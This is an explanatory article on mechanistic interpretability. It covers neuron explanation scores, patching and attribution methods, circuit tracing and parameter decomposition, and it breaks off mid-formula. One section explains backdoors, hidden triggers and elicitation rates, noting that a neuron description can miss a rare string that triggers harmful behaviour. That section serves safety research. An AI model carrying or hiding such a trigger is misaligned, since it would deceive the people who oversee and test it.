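# Explaining neural circuits and predicting which inputs trigger undesired behaviour

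## What is a neural circuit, and what do explanations of single neurons leave out?

In research on artificial neural networks, a neural circuit is a set of a network's components, and the connections between them, that accounts for one particular behaviour. The search for circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what a network does by breaking its internal computation into parts. Nobody designs that computation by hand. A network learns its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each component affects the next, by training on data, so researchers have to work out afterwards what each component does. Since 2023 they have used language models, the networks behind chatbots, to explain the components of other language models, at first one component at a time. That work led to two further questions: how to explain groups of components that compute something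 together, and how to predict which inputs will make a model misbehave.

### From text to prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("Submissions" may become "Sub" and "missions"). The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. Its attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token position separately. Both parts add their results to a running total, the residual stream. In the notation of Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, slightly simplified,

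rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where rᵢ is the residual stream after layer i, aᵢ the output of attention and mᵢ the output of the MLP. After the last layer the model converts the total into logits, one number for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is as the next one. After "The parents", a model with a grasp of English grammar gives "are" a higher logit than "is", and researchers often use the gap between two such logits to measure a behaviour.

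Each neuron in the MLP has an activation, which is one number for each token. The neuron's input weights determine when it becomes active. It adds a fixed output vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream, where later layers read it. One can know when a neuron is active and still know little about its input weights or output vector.

### Circuits, and neurons with several meanings

The circuits programme began with an image classifier, InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied it in *Zoom In* and made three claims that they called speculative. The first is that networks consist of features, which correspond to directions in a layer's activations. A direction is a weighted combination of neurons, and the simplest case is a single neuron. The second claim is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third is that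 similar features and circuits form in different models, though the paper had only anecdotal evidence for this.

Their best-known example is a family of neurons that detect curves, each at its own orientation. The weights feeding into such a neuron are interpretable. Detectors for simpler curves in the previous layer excite it where they lie along the curve at a similar orientation, and inhibit it where they point the opposite way. A larger circuit, spanning four layers, recognises dogs' heads. It has separate pathways for heads that face left and heads that face right. These pathways inhibit each other, then merge into neurons that respond to both.

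Other neurons were harder to explain this way. One in InceptionV1 responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no visible common factor. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found a neuron in a small language model that was active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and they make circuits much harder to trace. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 possible relations.

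The leading explanation for why training produces neurons that respond to several unrelated features is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but it can fit far more that are nearly at right angles. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in small artificial networks. Superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that most features are absent from most inputs and so seldom interfere with each other. For example, InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars and little else, but in the next layer it spreads the car feature over neurons that mostly detect dogs.

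Superposition may not be the only reason a neuron responds to several features. Bricken and colleagues describe a toy model with one neuron, either on or off, and four equally common features A, B, C and D, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that responds to two features, even though no features are in superposition.

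A common remedy is to change the unit of analysis. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active features out of many. It approximates the activation vector x as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is a feature's direction, each f says how active that feature is, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error of the approximation and the total activity of the features, which pushes most of the f values to zero. Bricken and colleagues split a layer of 512 neurons into 4,096 features in this way. A transcoder uses the same kind of sparse features for a different job: it imitates what the layer computes, from input to output, where the autoencoder only rewrites the activations at one point. Whether one needs either is now in dispute. Arora and colleagues report that, when they took neurons' activations at the right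 point inside the MLP and used a better method for assigning credit, circuits made of plain neurons were as small as circuits made of autoencoder features.

Researchers test a proposed circuit, whatever units it is made of, by intervening on it. Ablation sets a component's activation to zero or to its average value to see how the output changes. Steering scales an activation or adds to it to shift the output. A circuit is faithful to the extent that it reproduces the whole model's behaviour when everything outside it is ablated.

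Circuits also differ in how many inputs they cover. An attribution graph traces the influences behind one output on one prompt. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) contrasts this with a global analysis, which could let researchers reason about the model more broadly. A subnetwork is global in this sense, because it is a subset or component of the model's weights that carries out one function over many inputs.

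### Explain, simulate, score

Tracing curve detectors by hand took a lot of work, and language models have far more neurons than anyone could inspect. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for the first step, explaining what individual neurons do. They explained neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

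The procedure has three steps. To explain a neuron, they showed GPT-4 the text excerpts on which that neuron was most active, with its activation beside each token, and asked for a short description of what the neuron responds to. To simulate, they gave GPT-4 the description and fresh text, without the true activations, and had it predict the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. To score, they computed the correlation between prediction and truth over all tokens:

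score = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √[Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²]

Here, a is the true activation at a token, s is the simulated activation, and bars denote averages. A perfect match scores 1, and an unrelated guess scores about 0.

For example, suppose a neuron's activations on the six tokens of "It rained. We left." are 0, 0, 8, 0, 0 and 6, and its description is "full stops". A simulator that predicts 10 at each full stop and 0 elsewhere scores about 0.985.

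In practice, the vast majority of neurons scored poorly. OpenAI released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons, and just over 1,000 of them, roughly one in 300, scored at least 0.8. OpenAI judged most of these to be not very interesting. Stronger explainer models did better, but GPT-4 still wrote worse explanations than people did. Scores also fell as the subject model grew, which is a problem for applying the method to frontier models.

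Part of the problem was treating neurons as the unit to explain. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of lecture notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes an experiment in which Bills and colleagues adjusted directions in layer 10 until GPT-4 could explain them well. The directions had an average explanation score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This is consistent with neurons being the wrong unit, although a search that optimises for the score should be expected to find high scores.

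The score has its own weakness, because a modest score can come from telling active excerpts from inactive ones, with little skill at picking out the tokens that matter. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) re-examined 400 of the GPT-2 neurons. The test set for each neuron mixes excerpts on which it is highly active with random ones, and the released files list the five most active excerpts first. A rule that ignores the description and predicts activity throughout those five scored 0.227 on average, while GPT-4's simulator, which had the descriptions, scored 0.160. Chen chose the rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4 was not given the ordering, so this is not evidence that GPT-4 cheated. The descriptions did contain useful information, since shuffling them among neurons lowered a different simulator's average score from 0.197 to 0.017.

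### Cheaper and better descriptions

A year later, the research organisation Transluce applied the method to a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) kept the three steps but carried them out differently. They highlighted the active tokens in each excerpt because they suspected that a column of numbers made the text hard for the explainer to use. They also sampled many candidate descriptions for each neuron and kept the highest-scoring one. For one neuron in a late layer, the candidate "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

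Scoring that many candidates with a large model would have cost too much, so they trained a small model to act as the simulator and trained the explainer on its own best past descriptions. The resulting database covers all 458,752 neurons and cost about $0.046 per neuron, or about $21,000 in total.

The machine-written descriptions scored 0.61 on average, against 0.55 for a human expert's. The comparison used 100 neurons and one annotator, an author of the work whom the team had picked as the best scorer among four. The annotator could revise each description against the simulator's score and spent under four minutes on each neuron. Because the simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions, the team repeated the test with a model that had no such training, and the averages fell to 0.38 for the machine and 0.34 for the human. So the machine matched a human expert working quickly,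 but the scores depend heavily on which model does the simulating. The difference between 0.61 and the average of 0.151 that Choi and colleagues quote from Bills and colleagues therefore can't be read as progress in explanation, since the subject model, the text and the simulator had all changed.

### What the neuron does next

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that even a description with a perfect score would cover only how a neuron's activity depends on the input text, not the neuron's downstream effects. They gave the example of a neuron that is active on full stops, which could be signalling that the next word should start with a capital letter or adding one to a count of sentences. In the invented example above, the description "full stops" scores 0.985 in either case, but the two neurons would belong to different circuits. Ablating the first might stop its model from capitalising,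 while ablating the second might make its model lose track of how many sentences it had written.

The method also did not address how earlier components cause the activation. In the work on images, Olah and colleagues had given seven kinds of evidence for their curve detectors, three of which came from the connections. The incoming weights showed a way of detecting curves, the later features that used the detectors were for shapes such as circles and spirals, and weights set by hand on the same plan behaved much like the originals. The automated method scaled up the part of that work that consists of looking at examples. Transluce's version has the same gap, and Choi and colleagues list among their limitations that their pipeline describes what a component represents but not how the model reaches its decisions.

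Bills and colleagues also devised a score that measures effects. They replaced a neuron's true activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed, compared with replacing them with the neuron's average. This test took a lot of compute, so they mostly used correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the GPT-4 descriptions as causal claims, checking whether each neuron carries the concept its description names. Even the highest-confidence descriptions had high error rates and little or no causal effect. Later work has started to describe what neurons do to the output as well. *ADAG* (2026), a system for describing circuits automatically, uses one model to describe what activates a neuron and, separately, which continuations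 the neuron promotes.

### From ordinary text to unusual inputs

OpenAI's researchers also warned that even high-scoring descriptions could do very poorly on unfamiliar text. A description fitted to examples records a correlation, which may hold on ordinary text but fail on other kinds. Transluce's tool revealed mild cases of this, in which neurons that seemed to be about the Bible were active on unrelated passages. Choi and colleagues drew on a million chat conversations and a large sample of web pages, but they gave their explainer only the excerpts with the highest activations. They sometimes found behaviours that depended on neurons active below that range, where the description may not apply.

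This flaw is tolerable for everyday purposes but more serious for safety, because the inputs that cause trouble are often unusual. Olah (2023) notes in *Interpretability Dreams* that safety calls for claims such as "a model will never lie", whereas machine learning normally deals in averages over a known range of inputs. Suppose a neuron is active on legal language and also on one odd string of characters that triggers harmful behaviour. If the string isn't in the sample, the description "legal language" can get an excellent score, and people who read it won't know about the string.

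A trigger is the property or string in an input that sets off a behaviour. Someone can plant a trigger by training a backdoor into a model, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the trigger is present. Trigger reconstruction is the attempt to recover an unknown trigger from the model itself. Other triggers are accidents of training, such as a phrase that stops a model from refusing as it usually would.

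Even with the trigger present, the behaviour may not appear every time, because a model normally picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different responses. The elicitation rate is the share of sampled responses to a prompt that show the behaviour. If 3 out of 1,000 responses show it, the rate is 0.3 per cent. A model can have a rate of zero on nearly all prompts and close to 100 per cent on a few. If one prompt in a million contained a trigger that always worked, a tester who tried 10,000 random prompts would have about a 1 per cent chance of encountering it.

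## How do researchers find the circuit behind an output?

To find out which parts of a model produce an output, researchers change the parts and watch what happens to the output. The basic experiment is activation patching, which runs the model on two prompts that differ in one fact and copies an activation from one run into the other. For the prompts "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is", the experiment goes like this, with invented numbers:

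1. Run the model on "The parents" and save every activation. The logit of "are" exceeds the logit of "is" by 3.
2. Run the model on "The parent". The gap is now −2.
3. Run "The parent" again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved in step 1, and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure the gap again. If it has risen from −2 to 1, the patch has restored 3 of the 5 points, so this component carries much of the information about number.

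Researchers can also do the reverse and copy the singular activation into the plural run, which shows how much the model's normal behaviour depends on that component.

The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. These two prompts differ only in grammatical number, so patching will miss a component that detects that a verb should come next, because its activation is much the same in both runs. Ablation needs no second prompt, but replacing activations with zeros or averages may push the network too far from any state it reaches on actual text. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) cite this argument in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* and prefer activations from a second real prompt.

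### The indirect-object circuit

Researchers still test their methods on a circuit that Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described in *Interpretability in the Wild*. They studied how GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model assigned the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3 per cent of the time, and the gap averaged 3.56.

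For their second prompt, Wang and colleagues kept the sentence but replaced the names with three unrelated ones, so that no name occurred twice and nothing indicated an answer. A head can affect the output directly or by changing what later heads do, and ordinary patching doesn't separate these effects. Their refinement, path patching, separates them by sending the new activation only along chosen connections, while the rest of the network receives the original one.

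They began at the output and worked backwards. When they patched each head's direct path to the logits, only a few heads in the last layers had much effect. Three of these, which the team called name mover heads, raise the logit of the right name. An attention head draws on earlier tokens in proportion to a set of weights, and at the end of the sentence these three heads put an average weight of 0.59 on "Mary". To check whether they copy names in general, the team calculated what each would output if it put all its weight on a given name. That name was among the five tokens with the highest logits more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

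To learn why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John", the team patched the paths into the name movers' queries, the vectors that determine where a head attends. They found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that feed into these queries. With all four patched, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary", so these four heads normally steer attention away from the repeated name. The four heads get their information from heads at the second "John". Some of the heads at the second "John" attend back to the first "John" and pass on its position, which marks the name as a duplicate.

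The full circuit has 26 heads. According to Wang and colleagues, it finds the names, discards the one that appears twice, and outputs the one that remains. When they replaced all the other heads' activations with averages, the circuit kept 87 per cent of the logit gap. Their account covers only attention heads. GPT-2 small could still do the task without any single MLP after the first layer, but not without all of them, so some of the computation happens outside the circuit.

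The team also ablated all three name movers together, expecting the behaviour to break down. The logit gap fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads that don't normally copy the name did so instead. Patching one head at a time in an intact model would not find these backup heads. A small effect can therefore mean either that a component is irrelevant or that something else can replace it.

### Automating the search

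Conmy and colleagues noticed that Wang's team and several others had followed the same routine. Each team chose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a metric, decided how finely to divide the model, and then patched repeatedly to rule out the parts that didn't matter for the behaviour. Conmy and colleagues proposed an algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), that automates the patching.

ACDC treats the model as a graph. In most of the experiments, the nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and an edge is a connection through which one node's output reaches a later node. Starting from the output, the algorithm goes through the nodes and tries to remove each one's incoming edges one by one. To remove an edge, it replaces the edge's activation with the one from the second prompt. It then compares the reduced graph's predictions with the full model's by KL divergence, a measure of how far apart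 two probability distributions are. If removing the edge increases the divergence by less than a threshold τ, the algorithm leaves it out. The edges that remain at the end make up the circuit.

One test of the ACDC algorithm used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's 32,000 edges. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these edges covered all five types of component in the circuit they had identified. In other tests, the results depended on the metric, the threshold and, in one case, the order in which the algorithm tried the edges. ACDC also tended to miss components that work against the right answer. For example, it found the heads in the indirect-object circuit that lower the correct name's logit only when it used KL divergence with a very small threshold.

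The larger problem is the amount of compute ACDC needs, because it runs the model again for each edge it tests. GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, has tens of thousands of edges even when the nodes are whole attention heads and MLPs, and it would have far more if the nodes were single neurons.

### Gradients in place of patching

Calculus offers a cheaper estimate. The derivative of a metric L with respect to an activation a says how much L changes per unit of a, and a single backward pass, the computation that supplies derivatives during training, gives this number for every activation at once. If patching would change the activation from a to a′, then

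change in L ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

This is attribution patching. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used it to score every edge in a model with two forward passes and one backward pass, however many edges there were. When there is no second prompt, researchers can compare the activation with zero. The score of a neuron is then its activation times the derivative of the target logit y:

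score = a · ∂y/∂a

This estimates how much the logit would fall if the neuron were silent. Suppose a model gives "Austin" a logit of 10 and has three neurons of interest, and we keep neurons whose score is at least 0.5 per cent of the logit, or 0.05. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Neuron | Activation | Derivative of the logit | Score | Kept? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 | Yes |
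| B | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | Yes |
| C | 6.0 | 0.005 | 0.03 | No |

Pruning removes neuron C, the most active of the three, because C barely affects the logit, but keeps neuron B even though B is nearly inactive.

Researchers score edges the same way, with a later neuron in place of the logit. Suppose each unit of A's activation raises B's activation by 0.1. Then A supplies 4.0 × 0.1 = 0.4 of B's 0.5, or 80 per cent. B's score is 1.0, so A contributes 0.8 to the logit through B. The other 1.2 of A's score reaches the output by other routes.

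The method can miss important neurons because a derivative describes only small changes, and silencing a neuron can be a large change. Suppose the logit rises by 3 as neuron C's activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays almost flat. At C's actual activation of 6, the derivative is close to zero, so the method discards C. But silencing C would lower the logit by about 3, which would make it the most important neuron in the table.

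Syed and colleagues found that the estimates for individual edges were poor. In a small model that completes documentation for computer code, the gradient scores explained only 27 per cent of the variance in the true patching effects and overstated those effects by a factor of about two. Ranking edges by these scores still recovered previously published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, although people drew up those circuits by hand and they may contain mistakes. The team got better results by pruning with gradients first and then running ACDC on the remaining edges.

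Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the errors of attribution patching on models with up to 9 billion parameters. In each of 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five components with the largest true effects was between 7 and 69 per cent of the range of true effects. In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, a head that detects duplicate tokens ranked 7th by patching but 27th by gradients, which understated its effect more than fourfold. A researcher who kept only the top 20 heads by gradients would have missed it.

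Most of the error came from how the rest of the network responds to the change, and little from the curvature of the component's own activation function. For a single neuron that changes by δ, the largest missing term is

½ · δ² · ∂²L/∂a²

where the second derivative runs through all the later layers. Adding this term costs one more backward pass, and it moved the misplaced head up to 12th. Zhang and Wang also use the term as a warning sign: when it is large relative to the original score, the score needs checking. For large changes they split the path from a to a′ into several steps and correct each one. On the indirect-object task in Llama 3.1 8B, five steps brought the error down from 20 to 4 per cent. On factual recall in the same model, the error only fell from 53 to 49 per cent, so recalling facts remains a weak spot for gradient estimates even with the correction.

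### Tracing features through a replacement model

Attention heads and whole MLPs are coarse units, and each plays many unrelated roles in different texts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) describes a method that uses features as its nodes and traces one prompt at a time. The method also handles the curvature problem differently, by building a second model in which the effect of one feature on the next is exactly linear.

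The second model relies on a cross-layer transcoder. An ordinary transcoder imitates the MLP in a single layer. In the cross-layer kind, a feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The imitation of the MLP output at layer ℓ is therefore a sum over all the layers up to that point:

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) · a(k), for k from 1 to ℓ

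Here a(k) holds the activations of the features that read at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds the vectors they write at layer ℓ. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises both error and feature activity.

Cross-layer transcoders produce shorter graphs than ordinary transcoders because each feature can write to many layers. In a prompt that pairs Zagreb with Croatia and then names Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders gave a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next, while the cross-layer transcoder had Copenhagen features only at layer 1. For one comparison prompt, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with ordinary ones. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if the underlying model builds up the Copenhagen signal layer by layer, the graph hides that process.

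Ameisen and colleagues replace all the MLPs with the transcoder and call the result the replacement model. Their best version for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features and predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80 per cent confidence, which excluded the easiest cases.

A match on half the prompts isn't close enough for studying a particular output, so the researchers build a local replacement model for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the transcoder's output and the true MLP output. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. The researchers also freeze the attention patterns (the weights with which heads draw on earlier tokens) and the scaling factors that normalize the activations,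 using their values from the original run. The local model then reproduces the original's output exactly, but because it is built to do so, the match isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

With those parts frozen, everything between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by constants. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

edge(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

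where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up every linear route between them, through the residual stream and through the frozen attention heads. The edges into a feature add up to its input before the activation function. If a feature receives 3 from one feature, 2 from another and 1 from an error node, its input is 6, and anyone reading the graph can see that a sixth of it is unexplained. Frozen attention leaves a different gap, since the graph contains the information that a head moved but not the reason the head attended where it did.

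Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so pruning is essential. A small edge may matter if it lies on an important path, and for this reason the researchers score nodes by their influence along all paths. They take the size of each edge without its sign and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If A is the resulting table of edge strengths, then A² covers all paths of two edges, A³ all paths of three, and the total influence of every node on every other is

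B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A path made of two edges with strengths 0.5 and 0.4, for example, contributes 0.2. The algorithm keeps the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. At the default setting this removes about nine nodes in ten, at the cost of about 20 per cent of the behaviour that the graph explains.

The remaining graph can still have hundreds of nodes. The researchers labelled the features by hand, sometimes starting from machine-written labels, and grouped those with the same role into supernodes. In a prompt about the acronym of "National Digital Analytics Group", three features were active on "Digital", each responding to different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so the researchers grouped the three into one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping,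 but none of the methods they tried produced all the groups they needed.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Their opening example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". Haiku might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, as a person would, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

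The attribution graph contains both steps. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Separately, features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which raises the probability of capital cities in general. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both feed into a "say Austin" group, which raises the probability of the answer, Austin.

This circuit describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested whether it also holds in Haiku itself. They inhibited one supernode at a time by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal activations. Inhibiting the Dallas supernode weakened the Texas and "say Austin" supernodes but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and Haiku named other state capitals. Inhibiting the "capital" supernode weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left Texas about the same. When they inhibited "say a capital",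 Haiku gave answers that weren't capitals.

For a stricter test, they ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and found a matching graph, with California in the middle and Sacramento at the end. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California features from the other run. Haiku answered "Sacramento". Nothing in the prompt referred to California, so the answer must depend on an intermediate representation of the state. Swaps with places that are not US states also worked, but some needed a much stronger intervention.

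The swap is better evidence than the changes inside the network. Lindsey and colleagues held activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, which guarantees that some of the effects on other features agree with the graph. They treat changes in the model's output as the most important check. They also chose their labels and groups before seeing the intervention results, so they couldn't adjust them to fit.

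Lindsey and colleagues report that the two-step route exists alongside "shortcut" reasoning, so the circuit explains only part of why Haiku says "Austin". They also chose this example from their successes, and they estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Circuits made of plain neurons

Training a cross-layer transcoder takes a lot of computation, and its errors leave gaps in every graph. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues, most of them at Transluce, argued that researchers may be able to avoid both problems by using the model's own neurons, which can give circuits that are just as small.

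Many earlier comparisons treated the numbers in the MLP's output vector as neurons, but each of those numbers mixes contributions from all the layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues first switched to the activations inside the MLP, before the mixing. An activation function acts on each of these separately, which encourages training to give individual neurons their own meanings. This switch alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

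They tested subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts came in pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent". Some were harder, such as "The secretaries near the cars", where the noun nearest the verb isn't the subject. For each of four sentence types, the team scored the neurons on 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones, replaced the other neurons' activations with their averages, and measured the logit gap between the two verb forms on 40 new pairs. They did the same with features from publicly available sparse autoencoders.

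The scoring method also mattered. The team began with integrated gradients, which averages the derivative at several points between the two activations. In the example of neuron C, some of those points could fall on the steep stretch that a single derivative misses. With ten points per score, circuits made of neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of autoencoder features. This difference disappeared when the team switched to RelP (relevance patching), which needs only one backward pass. About 100 neurons were then enough to control the behaviour. A circuit of about 200 reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly, and ablating those 200 removed the behaviour almost entirely.

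RelP multiplies an activation by a derivative, as before, but takes the derivative in a version of the network where each nonlinear operation has been replaced by a linear one that gives the same output on the current input. Three of its rules hold part of an operation constant:

- In attention, the weights on earlier tokens stay fixed, as in Anthropic's method.
- In normalisation, which divides a vector by a measure of its own size, the divisor stays fixed.
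- In Llama's activation function, x · σ(x), where σ(x) is a number between 0 and 1, the factor σ(x) stays fixed.

For example, at x = 2 in the activation function x·σ(x), σ(x) is about 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The ordinary derivative is 1.09, so multiplying the input by the derivative attributes 2.18 to the input, which is more than the whole output. With σ(x) held fixed, the slope is 0.88 and the product is exactly the output, 1.76.

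One more rule applies where the network multiplies two computed numbers, as Llama's MLPs do for every neuron. If the numbers are 3 and 4, the product is 12, and ordinary gradients assign the full 12 to each factor. RelP halves this to 6 each. Together, the rules keep the total score the same at every layer. A score may still differ from the true effect of an ablation, so Arora and colleagues ran their final tests on the unmodified model.

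A small set of neurons can still be densely connected. When the team started from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and pruned edges instead, they needed about 100,000 edges to reproduce just over 80 per cent of the behaviour.

Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas experiment on the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping neurons that scored at least 0.5 per cent of the combined logits of the five likeliest next tokens. After excluding 12 by hand, they had 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions in Transluce's database, and these fell into six groups that matched Anthropic's: Dallas, state, capital, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", and suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states.

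Finding the same steps in another company's model, with different units, suggests that the Dallas circuit isn't an artefact of transcoders. But people selected the 23 neurons when Anthropic's categories were already known, which weakens this evidence. A later system from the same group, ADAG, automates the grouping and labelling.

The two teams also disagree about how neurons compare with transcoders. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoder features beat neurons on all their measures, but they set every neuron below a cut-off to zero. Arora and colleagues object that a fair test would have kept all the neurons and changed nothing else in the tracing method. Their own comparison used autoencoders rather than cross-layer transcoders and tested a simple agreement task, so it doesn't settle the question for harder behaviour.

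Their strongest result for individual neurons came from a set of 50 questions about state capitals. One neuron in layer 23, which Transluce's database describes as active on the word "is" when the text refers to state capitals, had the highest score in the "say a capital" group. On most of the questions, the team could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", by changing only that neuron's activation.

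## Can a network be split into subnetworks that hold for every input?

The attribution graph for the Dallas prompt shows which features led to "Austin", but a researcher has to trace more prompts to find out where else those features matter. The network's weights are the same for every prompt. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* presents them as the natural place to look for a global description of a network, because a weight gives the direct effect of one unit on another in every context. But the weights between polysemantic neurons are hard to interpret.

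Researchers have tried to get around this in two ways. Parameter decomposition rewrites a trained network's weights as a sum of simpler parts. Weight-sparse training produces a new network in which nearly all the weights are zero, which leaves fewer connections to explain.

### Writing the weights as a sum

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that a network doesn't use all of its machinery on every input. Suppose a model has stored the fact that the sky is blue. The fact may involve many neurons in several layers, but one combination of weights should implement it. Removing that combination should change the output only on inputs where the model uses the fact.

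If θ is the full list of a network's weights, the goal is to write

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

where each component P is a list of the same length, possibly with many zeros. Endless sums would satisfy this equation, so Braun and colleagues set three requirements:

- The components add up to the original weights. They call this faithfulness, but it is stricter than the faithfulness of a circuit, since two networks with different weights can behave identically.
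- On any one input, as few components as possible are enough to reproduce the output.
- Each component is simple, meaning that it involves few layers and that its matrices have low rank. A matrix of rank one, the simplest kind, reads a single direction in the activations and writes a single direction.

Without the third requirement, the whole network could count as one component. Without the second, each neuron could count as its own component, which would be accurate but would leave each neuron's meanings mixed together.

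One of their test cases is a small network from *Toy Models of Superposition* that squeezes five features into two numbers and then recovers them:

output = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W has two rows and five columns, one column for each feature, and training arranges the columns like five evenly spaced spokes of a wheel. In an idealised version, each column has a length of about 1.2 and each entry of b is −0.45. Suppose only feature 1 is present, with value 1:

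1. Multiplying by WᵀW gives 1.45 for feature 1, 0.45 for each of its two neighbours, and −1.17 for the other two.
2. Adding b gives 1, 0, 0, −1.62 and −1.62, and ReLU turns the negative numbers into zeros. The network has recovered its input.
3. Now set every column except the first to zero. The products are 1.45 and four zeros, and after b and ReLU the output is again 1 for feature 1 and 0 for the rest.

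The network therefore needs only column 1 for this input. This suggests splitting W into five components, each containing one column of W and zeros elsewhere. They add up to W, each has rank one, and an input with one feature needs only one of them. Splitting W into its two rows also gives rank-one components that add up to W, but if column 1 lies along an axis, the other four features each need both rows. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, cannot find the five columns because it gives at most two parts for a matrix with two rows.

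Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), learns the components by minimising three losses. The first is the squared difference between the sum of the components and the original weights. To compute the second, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters on an input, runs the network with only the k components that matter most, and measures how much the output differs from the original. The third penalises active components that have high rank or are spread over many layers.

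In the five-feature network, the learned components pointed in almost the same directions as the true columns (an average cosine similarity of 0.998) but were about 11 per cent too short. In a harder test, a network with 50 neurons computed 100 simple functions, so the functions had to share neurons. APD found a component for each function. Ablating half of the components usually made little difference as long as the ones for the active inputs were kept, though some components also computed part of a second function.

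APD was impractical for anything larger. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and users have to choose k in advance, although nobody knows how many components a real model uses. Gradient-based importance scores can also be wrong, as in attribution patching.

### Testing every combination

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with the memory problem by splitting each weight matrix W into rank-one subcomponents:

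W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + uₙvₙᵀ

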